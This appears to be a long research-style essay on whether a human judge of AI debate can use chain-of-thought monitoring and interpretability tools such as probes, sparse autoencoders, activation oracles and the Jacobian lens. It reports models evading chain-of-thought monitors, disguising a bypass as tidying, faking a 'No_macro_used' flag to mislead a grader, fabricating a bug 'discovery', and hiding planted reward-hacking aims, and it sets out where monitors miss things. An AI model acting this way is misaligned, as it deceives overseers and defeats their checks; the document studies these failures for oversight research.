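OpenAI's tests of Astra fit this distinction. In one, the model had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the correct answer, which it only had to recall. But when a task required written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide that reasoning in unrelated text.

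The argument gives a judge limited protection because it applies only to reasoning that is hard for the debater, and a more capable debater can do more without writing anything down. A recommendation with serious consequences for the judge might take the debater very little thought. The models that learned from scrambled solutions also show that text can be useful to a model without being a sound explanation.

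How much a model can do before it writes also depends on its design. A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a word, so it can do more steps without writing them down. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of this design in Astra had alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design so far that nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

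Early evidence from small looped models is less alarming. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors still got much more information from the chain of thought than from the final answer. In several examples, adding loops shortened the answer and removed its mention of the cue, but the reasoning still mentioned it. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

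### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The most direct warning about relying on written reasoning comes from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. According to the system card, the main cause is that Astra more often produces a very short or empty chain of thought, which leaves a monitor with little to read. In several tests, the gap between the two models largely disappeared when their reasoning was the same length.

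Astra's chains of thought still had some gaps. One test, which closely matches the contractor example, checks whether a patient's opinion influences the model's answer to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer chains of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion. In a programming test, Astra often described a way around a restriction as ordinary code tidying, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a bypass. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a judge reading Astra's reasoning would have trouble recognising the bypass whether or not Astra meant to hide it.

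Astra's final answers were somewhat more informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the health test, they mentioned the patient's opinion more often, so a judge who saw only claims would have learned more from Astra. A monitor that could see everything still generally did worse with Astra, because the extra information in its answers didn't make up for what was missing from its reasoning.

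Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when instructed to.

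These last results come from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to control or hide its reasoning. But OpenAI also reports some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring simply because it knew it was being monitored, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not do. A debater would have a further reason to hide its reasoning if the judge could read it and training rewarded winning. OpenAI says it won't accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It names monitoring a model's activations as one possible addition to reading its chain of thought.

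## Can activations be put into words a judge can read?

Monitoring a debater's activations helps a judge only if someone can turn them into something a person can assess. A layer computes thousands of numbers for each token, and interpretability tools reduce these to a score, a labelled feature, a few words or a paragraph. More readable outputs tend to contain more that comes from the tool rather than the debater, so a judge needs to know what each tool adds.

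### Linear probes

A linear probe tests an activation for one thing that the investigator has chosen in advance. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and subtracts a threshold:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ − c

Here the h values are the activation, the w values are the weights and c is the threshold. A positive score counts as a detection. One way to find the weights is to subtract one average activation from another, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) do in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For a flattery probe, a developer could average the activations from answers the model had changed to please a rater, and separately average those from answers it hadn't changed.

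Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and the averages were (3, 1, 2) for flattering answers and (1, 1, 1) for honest ones. The difference gives the weights (2, 0, 1). Before subtracting the threshold, the average flattering answer scores 8 and the average honest one scores 3, so the developer sets c halfway between them, at 5.5. Just before recommending builder A, Alice has the activation (2.5, 4, 1.5). Her score is

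2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 + 1 × 1.5 − 5.5 = 1,

which is positive, so the probe flags her answer.

Bob could show the judge this score along with the probe's error rate on cases with known answers. The score depends only on Alice's activation and simple arithmetic, but the label "flattery" comes from the examples the developer chose. If the raters in the flattering examples happened to write longer messages, the probe might be measuring message length instead.

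Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested a probe in a situation close to the contractor example. They used questions that the model Qwen3-32B answered one way without a hint and the other way when the user hinted at a preference. In its chain of thought, the model then defended the user's choice without mentioning the hint. Given one flattering and one honest case, the probe scored the flattering case higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would probably do worse on new examples, because the researchers tested it on the same examples they had trained it on.

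Bob can also mislead the judge by choosing which activations to show. A probe that wrongly flags one activation in a thousand will produce about ten false alarms over a 10,000-token chain of thought, even if Alice is honest. Bob could show the judge the worst of them, so the judge also needs to see the probe's scores for the rest of the chain of thought.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to choose a concept beforehand. During training it learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

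h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

The f values are the features and the a values are their strengths, most of which are zero. Alice's activation, (2.5, 4, 1.5), might be written as 4 × (0, 1, 0) plus 0.5 × (5, 0, 3). A person or a language model then labels each of these two features by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature's texts might all be about roofs and walls, and the other's might all show someone agreeing with a customer.

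Bob could show the judge a feature's label, its strength and a dozen of these texts. The strength comes from Alice's activation, but the label is somebody's interpretation. The judge can read the texts and decide whether "agreeing with a customer" is a fair label or whether "politeness" would fit just as well.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which features showed where an answer came from. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and further analysis suggested that this feature influenced the answer more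 than the tool's result did. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool.

The dictionary may have no feature for the concept that matters. The autoencoder can learn only concepts that were common enough in its training texts, so a debater's unusual motive might appear as several ordinary features instead of one specific to it.

### Decoders that answer questions

LatentQA, a method from 2024, produces full sentences. It trains one language model, the decoder, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training examples come from conversations where the researchers already know the answer, for instance because they told the model what to talk about.

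Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles. The tasks, described in a post of the same name, include answering yes/no questions, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment, and predicting the words just before or after the point an activation came from. In one test, they trained a model to play Taboo by helping the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. An oracle that received the model's activations identified both the game's aim and the secret word.

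Bob could ask an oracle "Why did the model choose A?" and show the judge the reply, "Because the user prefers it." No other tool gives such a direct answer. But the oracle is a language model that has learned to write plausible sentences, and the judge can't tell from the reply how much of it came from Alice's activations.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Their most effective change was a new set of questions. A language model split chains of thought in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. This and other changes raised the oracle's average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 means guessing.

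The improved oracles still often invent things, but repeating a question helps. On a secret-word task, an oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of those answers were right, although this left only 19.4% of the cases. In a debate, the judge should see all ten answers, since Bob could otherwise keep asking until he got an answer that helped his case.

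### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Bob could also influence an oracle through his choice of question. If he asks whether Alice was flattering the rater, the question itself suggests an answer. A natural language autoencoder, the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, receives no question. It consists of two language models that train together. The verbalizer gets an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original and ĥ is the rebuilt version, training reduces the average of

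‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between them. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives the reason for this roundabout approach, which is that nobody knows what an activation really encodes and so nobody can mark the description directly. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

In one case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, though the model had written nothing about a grader or about misleading one. If a debater did this, its opponent could show the judge both the script and the description.

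The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about Korean history, one named a historical source that wasn't in the passage. Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. These findings cover only claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't measure how often claims about the model's own thinking were false.

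The method is also slow, because each activation requires a description of about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A debater would have to choose which tokens to describe, perhaps by first using a probe that takes little compute.

### Words the model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, puts activations into words without a second language model. For any activation, it lists the words that the activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later.

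To build the lens, the researchers measured how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would alter the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a grid of numbers, J, for each layer. The average leaves out whatever is peculiar to one prompt. To read an activation h, they calculate

softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

J converts the activation into the form it would usually take by the final layer, norm rescales it, and W, the model's last step, gives every word in its vocabulary a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and works less well in the earlier layers. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) uses readings similar to the logit lens to model conflict between signals inside one network, not a debate before a judge.

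In one example, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens listed "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The listed words were therefore often part of the calculation. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, though *J-Space*, an outside account, reproduces a small example on an open model.

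The lens covers a small part of what a model computes. About 25 of its word directions were noticeably active at a time, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations. Some tasks didn't depend on them at all. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model still continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish, although it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language.

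Flattery could be automatic, like continuing the passage. If training has made it so, Alice might favour whatever a rater likes without any relevant word appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might miss well-practised misbehaviour in this way.

A judge could also misunderstand the words that do appear. "Fake" ranked high when Sonnet 4.5 recognised that a scenario was artificial, and when Opus 4.5 recognised that someone had planted false search results. It also ranked high when Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word apparently referred to something other people had made up in the first two cases and to the model's own fabrication in the third, so a judge who saw only the word couldn't tell which was meant.

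Assigning sides to the debaters could also make the lens show misleading words. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its answer with the option it liked less. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" ranked high in the lens. The model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. If the rules require Bob to defend builder B, the lens might show the same kind of objection, and Alice could present it as evidence of dishonesty.

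The table compares what each tool would let Bob show about Alice.

| Tool | What the judge would see | What the tool or its users add |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score | The choice of concept and of examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | A labelled feature with example texts | The dictionary and the label |
| Activation oracle | A sentence answering Bob's question | The wording, possible guesses, and any hint in the question |
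| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs | The wording and possible invented details |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of single words | The restriction to single words, and whatever Bob says they mean |

### Finding a planted aim

Gurnee et al. and Fraser-Taliente et al. tried their tools on a type of model that Marks et al. had designed for audits by planting an aim in it. The model was first trained on an invented academic paper describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

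Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens at the start of the model's answers. "Reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 words, even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the planted aim. But the researchers already knew which words to count. An investigator who didn't might have missed them among the ordinary words on the list, such as "assistant" and "chat".

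Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their auditor no such help. The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the underlying cause of the model's odd behaviour. It succeeded if it showed that the model had learned that this behaviour exploited errors in reward models. The auditor could always question the model, and the researchers varied the auditor's other tools.

With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could succeed without seeing the model's training data. In a typical success, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found a description of the model's activations that called this a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting reward models. The descriptions added nothing when the agent could search the texts from the model's initial training, because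 it found the invented paper there almost immediately.

The results depended heavily on which layer the activations came from. Descriptions of activations from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual biases. If Bob found nothing at one layer, the judge couldn't rule out evidence at another.

Gurnee and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the lens output as it began to answer. These words were common in the cheating model, even after safety training had made it behave well in conversation, and almost absent from a comparison model. But they were also common in an earlier version of the cheating model, which had been trained on documents about cheating but had not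 yet gone through the training that taught it to cheat. A judge who treated such words as proof of misconduct might have wrongly condemned that earlier version.

An auditor also has an easier question to answer than a debater does, because the auditor wants to know what a model is generally inclined to do and can use any trace of the aim, wherever it appears. In the contractor example, Bob has to show that a wish to please the rater affected one particular recommendation. Alice's activations might contain signs of a general tendency to flatter even if she chose A for the quality of its work.

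### When the words don't come from the activations

A decoder can give a correct answer without extracting anything new from the activations. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues call one form of this problem "text inversion". About 600,000 of the oracle's roughly one million training examples involved identifying words near the point where the activation came from. The oracle therefore learned to reconstruct nearby text, and it can answer questions from that text. If Alice has just written about the rater's preference, the oracle might report that she is thinking about it, which the judge could already tell from reading what she wrote.

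Jakkli and colleagues tested this with pairs of problems. In each pair, one problem was complete and the other left out needed information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in solutions to either version. Since the phrases were identical, only the activations could show whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

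In another test, the oracle predicted answers to arithmetic problems from the model's activations. It repeatedly gave 10 and 12, even when the correct answers were 138 and −8,369. About half of its answers to questions about the model's reasoning were too vague to be useful. Such answers are a particular problem in a debate because Bob can interpret them to suit his case and Alice has nothing definite to disprove.

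The oracle may also answer from its own memory. Jakkli and colleagues asked whether Qwen models were hiding information about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square. The oracle started as a copy of a Qwen model, so it had learned the same facts. On some prompts it revealed more of the censored information without activations than with them. The natural language autoencoder in the successful audits also started as a copy of the model with the planted aim, so it may also have drawn on its own memory. This hardly matters to an auditor, who learns about the aim either way, but a judge needs to know what Alice was thinking at a particular moment.

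A decoder trained from a copy of the debaters' model can also fail to reveal that model's faults. In *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, researchers trained oracles from models that already had an odd habit built in, and the oracles rarely identified it. This seems to conflict with the natural language autoencoder's success, but the tools and the planted behaviours were different, so the results don't show which outcome to expect in a debate. Developers who train a decoder from the debaters' own model would need to test it on faults the model is known to have.

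Bauer and colleagues, who include Nanda, think some of the earlier tests were too harsh. On their flattery task, the original oracle's yes/no answers were right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But when they compared a flattering case with an honest one, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability in the flattering case 83% of the time. A judge would therefore have learned more from the probability than from the answer. The scoring method explains only part of the difference between the results, because Jakkli and colleagues used the same kind of comparison in their own flattery test and got 60%.

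Oracles also do better with activations from more tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked one why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with the activation from a single token and 2.10 with activations from the last 50. The second score was higher than the model's own when it answered from the full text. But oracles that the researchers trained further on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple probes, so a probe may be the better choice if a debater already knows what to test for.

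### How far can interpretability go?

Researchers disagree about how much these tools will eventually be able to show. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of neural networks, discussed his doubts in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Wiblin summarized him as seeing no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Nanda said that people shouldn't expect interpretability, or any other field of safety research, to make them confident that a model isn't deceptive. But he also said that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful", and he wants to combine it with other safeguards.

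One of his reasons is that several explanations can fit the same result. Researchers once edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. The edit could have replaced the original fact, or it could have left that fact in place and added a much stronger one. Later work suggested the second explanation. After the edit, a passing mention of the Eiffel Tower could make the model say that Barack Obama was born in Rome.

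Fraser-Taliente and colleagues imagine something more ambitious, general-purpose models that translate between activations and ordinary language and could explain which earlier words shaped an activation or predict the result of an experiment without running it. Bauer and colleagues also expect that decoders may improve as language models do. The main results of 2026, which came after Nanda's interview, strengthen the case for useful partial reading, but they don't show that anyone can read everything relevant in a model. The Jacobian lens misses most of the activation, and the natural language autoencoder produces made-up details at about the same rate even after long training.

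*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues against a related proposal, that the field should give up on ambitious understanding and judge its tools by their performance on chosen safety tasks. Such a test could mislead. If the flattery probe had actually learned to measure message length, it might score well on the test cases and then fail on a rater who wrote a short message.

The value of a partly reliable tool to a judge depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a tool flags 60% of flattering recommendations and 5% of honest ones. If half of all recommendations are flattery, a flagged one has a 92% chance of being flattery. If one in a hundred is, the chance is about 11%, and most of the accusations Bob bases on flags would be false. A flag would still give the judge a reason to ask for better evidence, such as what Alice recommends when the rater has expressed no preference.

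## How could a human check what a debater points at?

Suppose Bob tells the judge that, just before Alice recommended builder A, one of her activations represented a wish to please the rater, and that this is why she chose A. He is claiming that Alice produced this activation while reading these messages, that it means what he says it means, that it affected her recommendation, and that he has left out nothing that would change the judge's mind.

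The judge has to check these claims separately, because one can be true while another is false. For example, Alice's activation might have affected her choice but represent something harmless, such as the fact that the rater has hired A before.

### Did this model produce this state on this input?

A developer can check an activation that Bob cites by running the model again. That requires the exact weights, the full input and, if the model chooses its words partly at random, a record of the random numbers it used. A program then compares the new activation with the one Bob cited. The two can differ slightly even if Bob cited his accurately, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. The program therefore has to accept close matches, or the developer has to keep the order of the calculation the same in both runs.

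Leaving this check to the judge's common sense would be risky. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested what a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, does with internal evidence from the wrong case. Qwen wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For some reports it also received readings from inside another model, Gemma 2 2B, such as labelled features that were active as Gemma processed the passage. In a control condition, these readings came from a different passage, and Qwen wasn't told. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better, except in the last column.

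| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Claims tied to the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and excerpts from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Qwen cited almost as much evidence when it came from the wrong passage (9.65 items per report) as when it came from the right one (10.13). It cited feature labels especially often, and many were broad terms such as "transparency" that could fit almost any AI policy. In the control condition, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. Someone who checked only the conclusions of these 39 would probably have noticed nothing wrong, and only 3 of them contained any warning about weak evidence.

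Yoo used small models and did not test whether people would make the same mistake. Qwen could also get the right answer from the passage alone, whereas a judge deciding why Alice chose A would depend much more on the internal evidence. But this mistake is easy to prevent, because a program that checked that each reading matched its passage would have rejected every swapped item.

Developers could use the same swap to test a judge by showing it some pointers from unrelated debates. If the judge accepted these as often as the real ones, the developers would know it was responding to how the evidence looked.

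### Narrowing the dispute to one step

If the judge can't run the model, or doesn't trust the machine that ran it, the debaters can settle the dispute by bisection, repeatedly cutting it in half, as in the debate about counting primes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use bisection in their simplest protocol for doubly-efficient debate.

Suppose Bob says that a probe gives Alice's activation a score of 1, and Alice says the score is −1. They agree on the weights and the input, and the calculation takes T steps. Bob has to state what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If Alice agrees, their dispute must concern the second half of the calculation, and if she disagrees, it concerns the first half. Bob then states what the memory contained halfway through the disputed half, and so on.

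A dispute over T steps narrows to a single step after about log₂ T rounds. A trillion steps take about 40 rounds, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly 1.1 trillion. The remaining step might be multiplying 2 by 2.5, which the judge can do unaided.

If Bob is lying, he can't avoid being caught. His account starts from a correct state and ends in a false one, so at some step it must go from correct to false. Alice can always choose the half that starts correctly and ends falsely. To do this, she needs to know the correct states, which she can calculate herself.

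A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token, so a trillion steps cover only about five tokens. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would take about two quadrillion steps, but bisection would still need only 51 rounds.

The contents of the memory are a bigger obstacle. In their slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the judge check each of the roughly log₂ T memory states that come up, and in a large model a single state could contain billions of numbers. Another of their protocols avoids this with cross-examination, in which the judge reads only the disputed step in a full record of the calculation and the few earlier entries it depends on.

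The debaters can check an interpretability tool in the same way, since a probe's score and a decoder's sentence are also calculated. Bisection could confirm that a decoder turned Alice's activation into "Because the user prefers it," but no single step in the arithmetic shows whether that sentence is true.

### Does the state mean what the debater says?

The judge can test Bob's interpretation by asking him to predict results. If a direction in Alice's activations represents a wish to please, its score should be high when the model changes an answer to suit a rater and low when the model notices the rater's preference but ignores it. Bob has to commit to these predictions before he sees the results, and the judge should choose cases that weren't used to build the probe.

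The choice of cases matters because a probe may detect surface statistics rather than what a model knows, as *MechELK* (2026) notes. To catch a flattery probe that actually measures message length, the judge could choose 25 flattering cases with long messages and 25 with short ones, plus 25 honest cases of each length. A probe that measures only length would be right on 50 of the 100 cases, no better than guessing.

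This kind of test needs cases where somebody knows the truth, such as models with planted faults. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. Probes of the middle layers could often still find the correct answer. This is encouraging for a judge because it shows that a model's activations can reveal knowledge that its answer contradicts. But the researchers could check the probes only because they already knew the correct answers.

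### A decoder that says what people would believe

A decoder could pass every test people can grade and still fail on the cases they need it for. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about the general problem of getting a model to report information it has about things people can't see for themselves.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. A bad plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense have information about the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the system's internal calculation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple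 cases where people are sure of the answer.

Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the system's internal information about what happened into words, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened, so training doesn't favour the translator. But if a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way nobody could detect, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. If people mislabel some of the training cases, training will even favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

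Bob's decoder could have the same fault. If developers trained it on recommendations that people had labelled as flattering or honest, it might have learned to predict what a careful reader would conclude about each one. It would then catch clumsy flattery, but if Alice's flattery left no visible sign, the decoder's output would indicate to the judge that she chose A for its quality.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator. One is to let a person carry out the tampering and label the case, since that person knows what happened. Suppose a person could find 100 weaknesses in the vault's software, and the attacker uses one that an ordinary observer overlooks. A reporter that simulated this observer would give the wrong answer, and training would correct it. But training might then produce a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100. That reporter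 would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

Another way is to have AI assistants teach people more about the world, perhaps through debate. But explaining something to people might take far more computation than training a network to predict it. Christiano and his colleagues therefore think debate would not solve the problem, even if it worked as well as its designers hope.

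Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on the system's internal state. If a real scene and a faked one look identical on camera, the simulator gives the same answer for both, while the translator gives different ones. However, a reporter could use the internal state only to choose randomly among answers a person would find plausible, so its answers would vary with the state without being more truthful. So if Bob shows that his decoder's output changes when Alice's activation changes, this doesn't prove that it reads her thoughts correctly.

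These worst-case arguments show that a decoder could learn to say what people would believe, not that existing decoders do. But Friedl, Ward and colleagues, who restate the problem using causal diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), also regard giving answers that humans would evaluate as true as a natural way for a model to generalise. The risk depends on the training, too. For example, training rewards a natural language autoencoder for rebuilding activations accurately, not for agreeing with people.

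Bob's task is in one respect harder than the one with the diamond. Christiano and his colleagues deliberately limited themselves to plain facts about the outside world and set aside questions about what an AI system is trying to do. A claim that Alice wanted to please the rater is about what Alice was trying to do, and people may disagree about what would make it true.

### Did it affect the answer?

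Bob can test whether a state influenced Alice's recommendation by changing the state and seeing whether the recommendation changes. He can change the state in three common ways. Ablation removes part of an activation, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Steering adds a direction to the activations to shift the model's behaviour in a particular way.

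The contractor example, with invented numbers, shows how patching might work. The model recommends A in 80 of 100 runs when the messages include the rater's preference for A, and in 30 of 100 when Bob deletes that preference. Bob then repeats the runs without the preference, but at one layer he copies in the activation from a run that had it. The model now recommends A in 60 runs. The patch has restored 30 of the 50 lost recommendations, or 60%, so the activation at that layer carries much of the preference's influence.

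Each method can mislead a judge:

| Method | How it can suggest an influence that wasn't there | How it can miss a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The change may disrupt the model generally, so that its answer changes for an unrelated reason. | The preference may reach the answer by two routes, so blocking one makes no difference. |
| Patching | The copied activation also contains other information, such as A's name, and this may be what changed the answer. | The preference may be spread over several layers or tokens, and copying one may not be enough. |
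| Steering | A strong enough push towards flattery could make an honest model flatter. | The direction may be slightly wrong, or the push too weak. |

Some of these mistakes are easy to guard against. If removing an equally large random part of the activation changes the answer just as often, Bob's ablation is weak evidence. Steering shows only what a direction can do to a model. To test what the direction did in the disputed run, Bob should remove it from that run, keep everything else the same, including the random numbers, and see whether Alice still recommends A.

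The result may also depend on the prompt's wording. Yoo used patching on Gemma 2 2B with short questions about how binding a rule was. Copying in activations from an intact version of the question restored about 20% of the model's lost preference for the right answer at layer 7 and 14% at layer 8, both above the 9% threshold Yoo set for counting a result as an effect. With a differently worded prompt, no layer reached the threshold. Bob could therefore try several wordings and show the judge only the one that worked. To prevent this, he should have to report every run and repeat the test with wordings that Alice or the judge chooses.

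Even if removing the activation changes Alice's recommendation, that doesn't confirm the label. The activation might represent the fact that the rater has hired A before, which would be a sensible reason for her recommendation.

### What was left out?

If Bob points to evidence selectively, Alice can point to evidence he left out. For example, if Bob shows the judge one token where the flattery probe gives a high score, she might show 40 others where the score was just as high while she was discussing the weather. The judge would learn that a high score is weak evidence of flattery. Alice has a strong incentive to look for such evidence, so this protects well against Bob leaving out anything that would help her.

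Debate does much less to uncover evidence that neither debater can find. When Bob searches Alice's activations and finds no flattery, there may be none, or his tools may be unable to detect it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes this limit mathematically. If a probe gives two states different readings, the states must differ, but identical readings prove that the states are the same only if the probe loses no information about them.

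The flattery probe from the earlier example, for instance, gives the second number in an activation a weight of zero, so (1, 1, 1) and (1, 9, 1) both score −2.5. If Alice represents a subtler kind of flattery with a large second number, the probe will never detect it.

A failed search can still lower the judge's estimate of how likely flattery is if the judge knows how often such searches succeed, just as a chain of thought that never mentions the rater's preference can. But developers can measure this success rate only on faults they already know about, such as planted ones. The rate for an unknown kind of fault could be close to zero.

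More tools help only if they have different blind spots. Mahran proves that an extra observer adds to what the others can jointly distinguish only if it can distinguish two cases that none of the others can tell apart. A second probe that also missed the second number would add nothing. A second debater with the same tools can search more of the material, but it can't find what those tools can't detect.

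Comparing different kinds of evidence is more promising. Suppose Alice can write whatever she likes in her chain of thought but can't influence the other evidence. Then, according to Mahran's analysis, she can hide only what all the other evidence misses, provided the judge checks that everything fits together. For example, if her chain of thought discusses only the quality of A's work, but she recommends B when the rater's preference is removed, her account doesn't fit her behavior. The analysis assumes exact readings, though, and a real judge would have to decide whether a mismatch indicated deception or noise.

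### How often can the judge afford to be wrong?

Even a judge who does all these checks will sometimes accept a false allegation. As with the tool that flags flattery, this matters most when misconduct is rare. Suppose misconduct lies behind 50 of 1,000 answers, or 5%. Bob alleges it every time, and the judge accepts 90% of the true allegations, which is 45. The number of false allegations the judge accepts then makes an enormous difference:

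| False allegations accepted | Number out of 950 | Share of accepted allegations that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285 | 14% |
| 10% | 95 | 32% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 83% |

If a judge accepts 30% of false allegations, about six out of seven of the debaters the judge condemns are innocent. For most of the condemned debaters to be guilty, the judge has to accept fewer than 5% of false allegations.

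Combining checks can screen out most false allegations, but it also makes the judge miss more real misconduct. Suppose 5% of allegations are true, and the checks on meaning, influence and omissions each let through 90% of true allegations and 30% of false ones. If their errors are independent, only 2.7% of false allegations will pass all three checks, and 59% of the accepted allegations will be true. The judge will also miss more than a quarter of the real misconduct. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a plausible but wrong label such as "flattery" could mislead the judge at every stage.

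A penalty for failed allegations might stop Bob from making one every time. But it would have to depend on the judge's verdict, so it would still favour convincing allegations, whether or not they were true.

### How many checks are enough?

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how many checks a person should make before accepting a claim from a language model whose internals the person can't see. They allow for mistakes by the person as well as by the model. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most

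1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Otherwise the person multiplies these figures together, one for each check, and accepts the claim once the product falls to a threshold chosen in advance. With a threshold of 5%, for example, a false claim has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, whatever the model outputs. The proof doesn't require the checks to be independent, but the limits on q and c must hold at every stage of the conversation.

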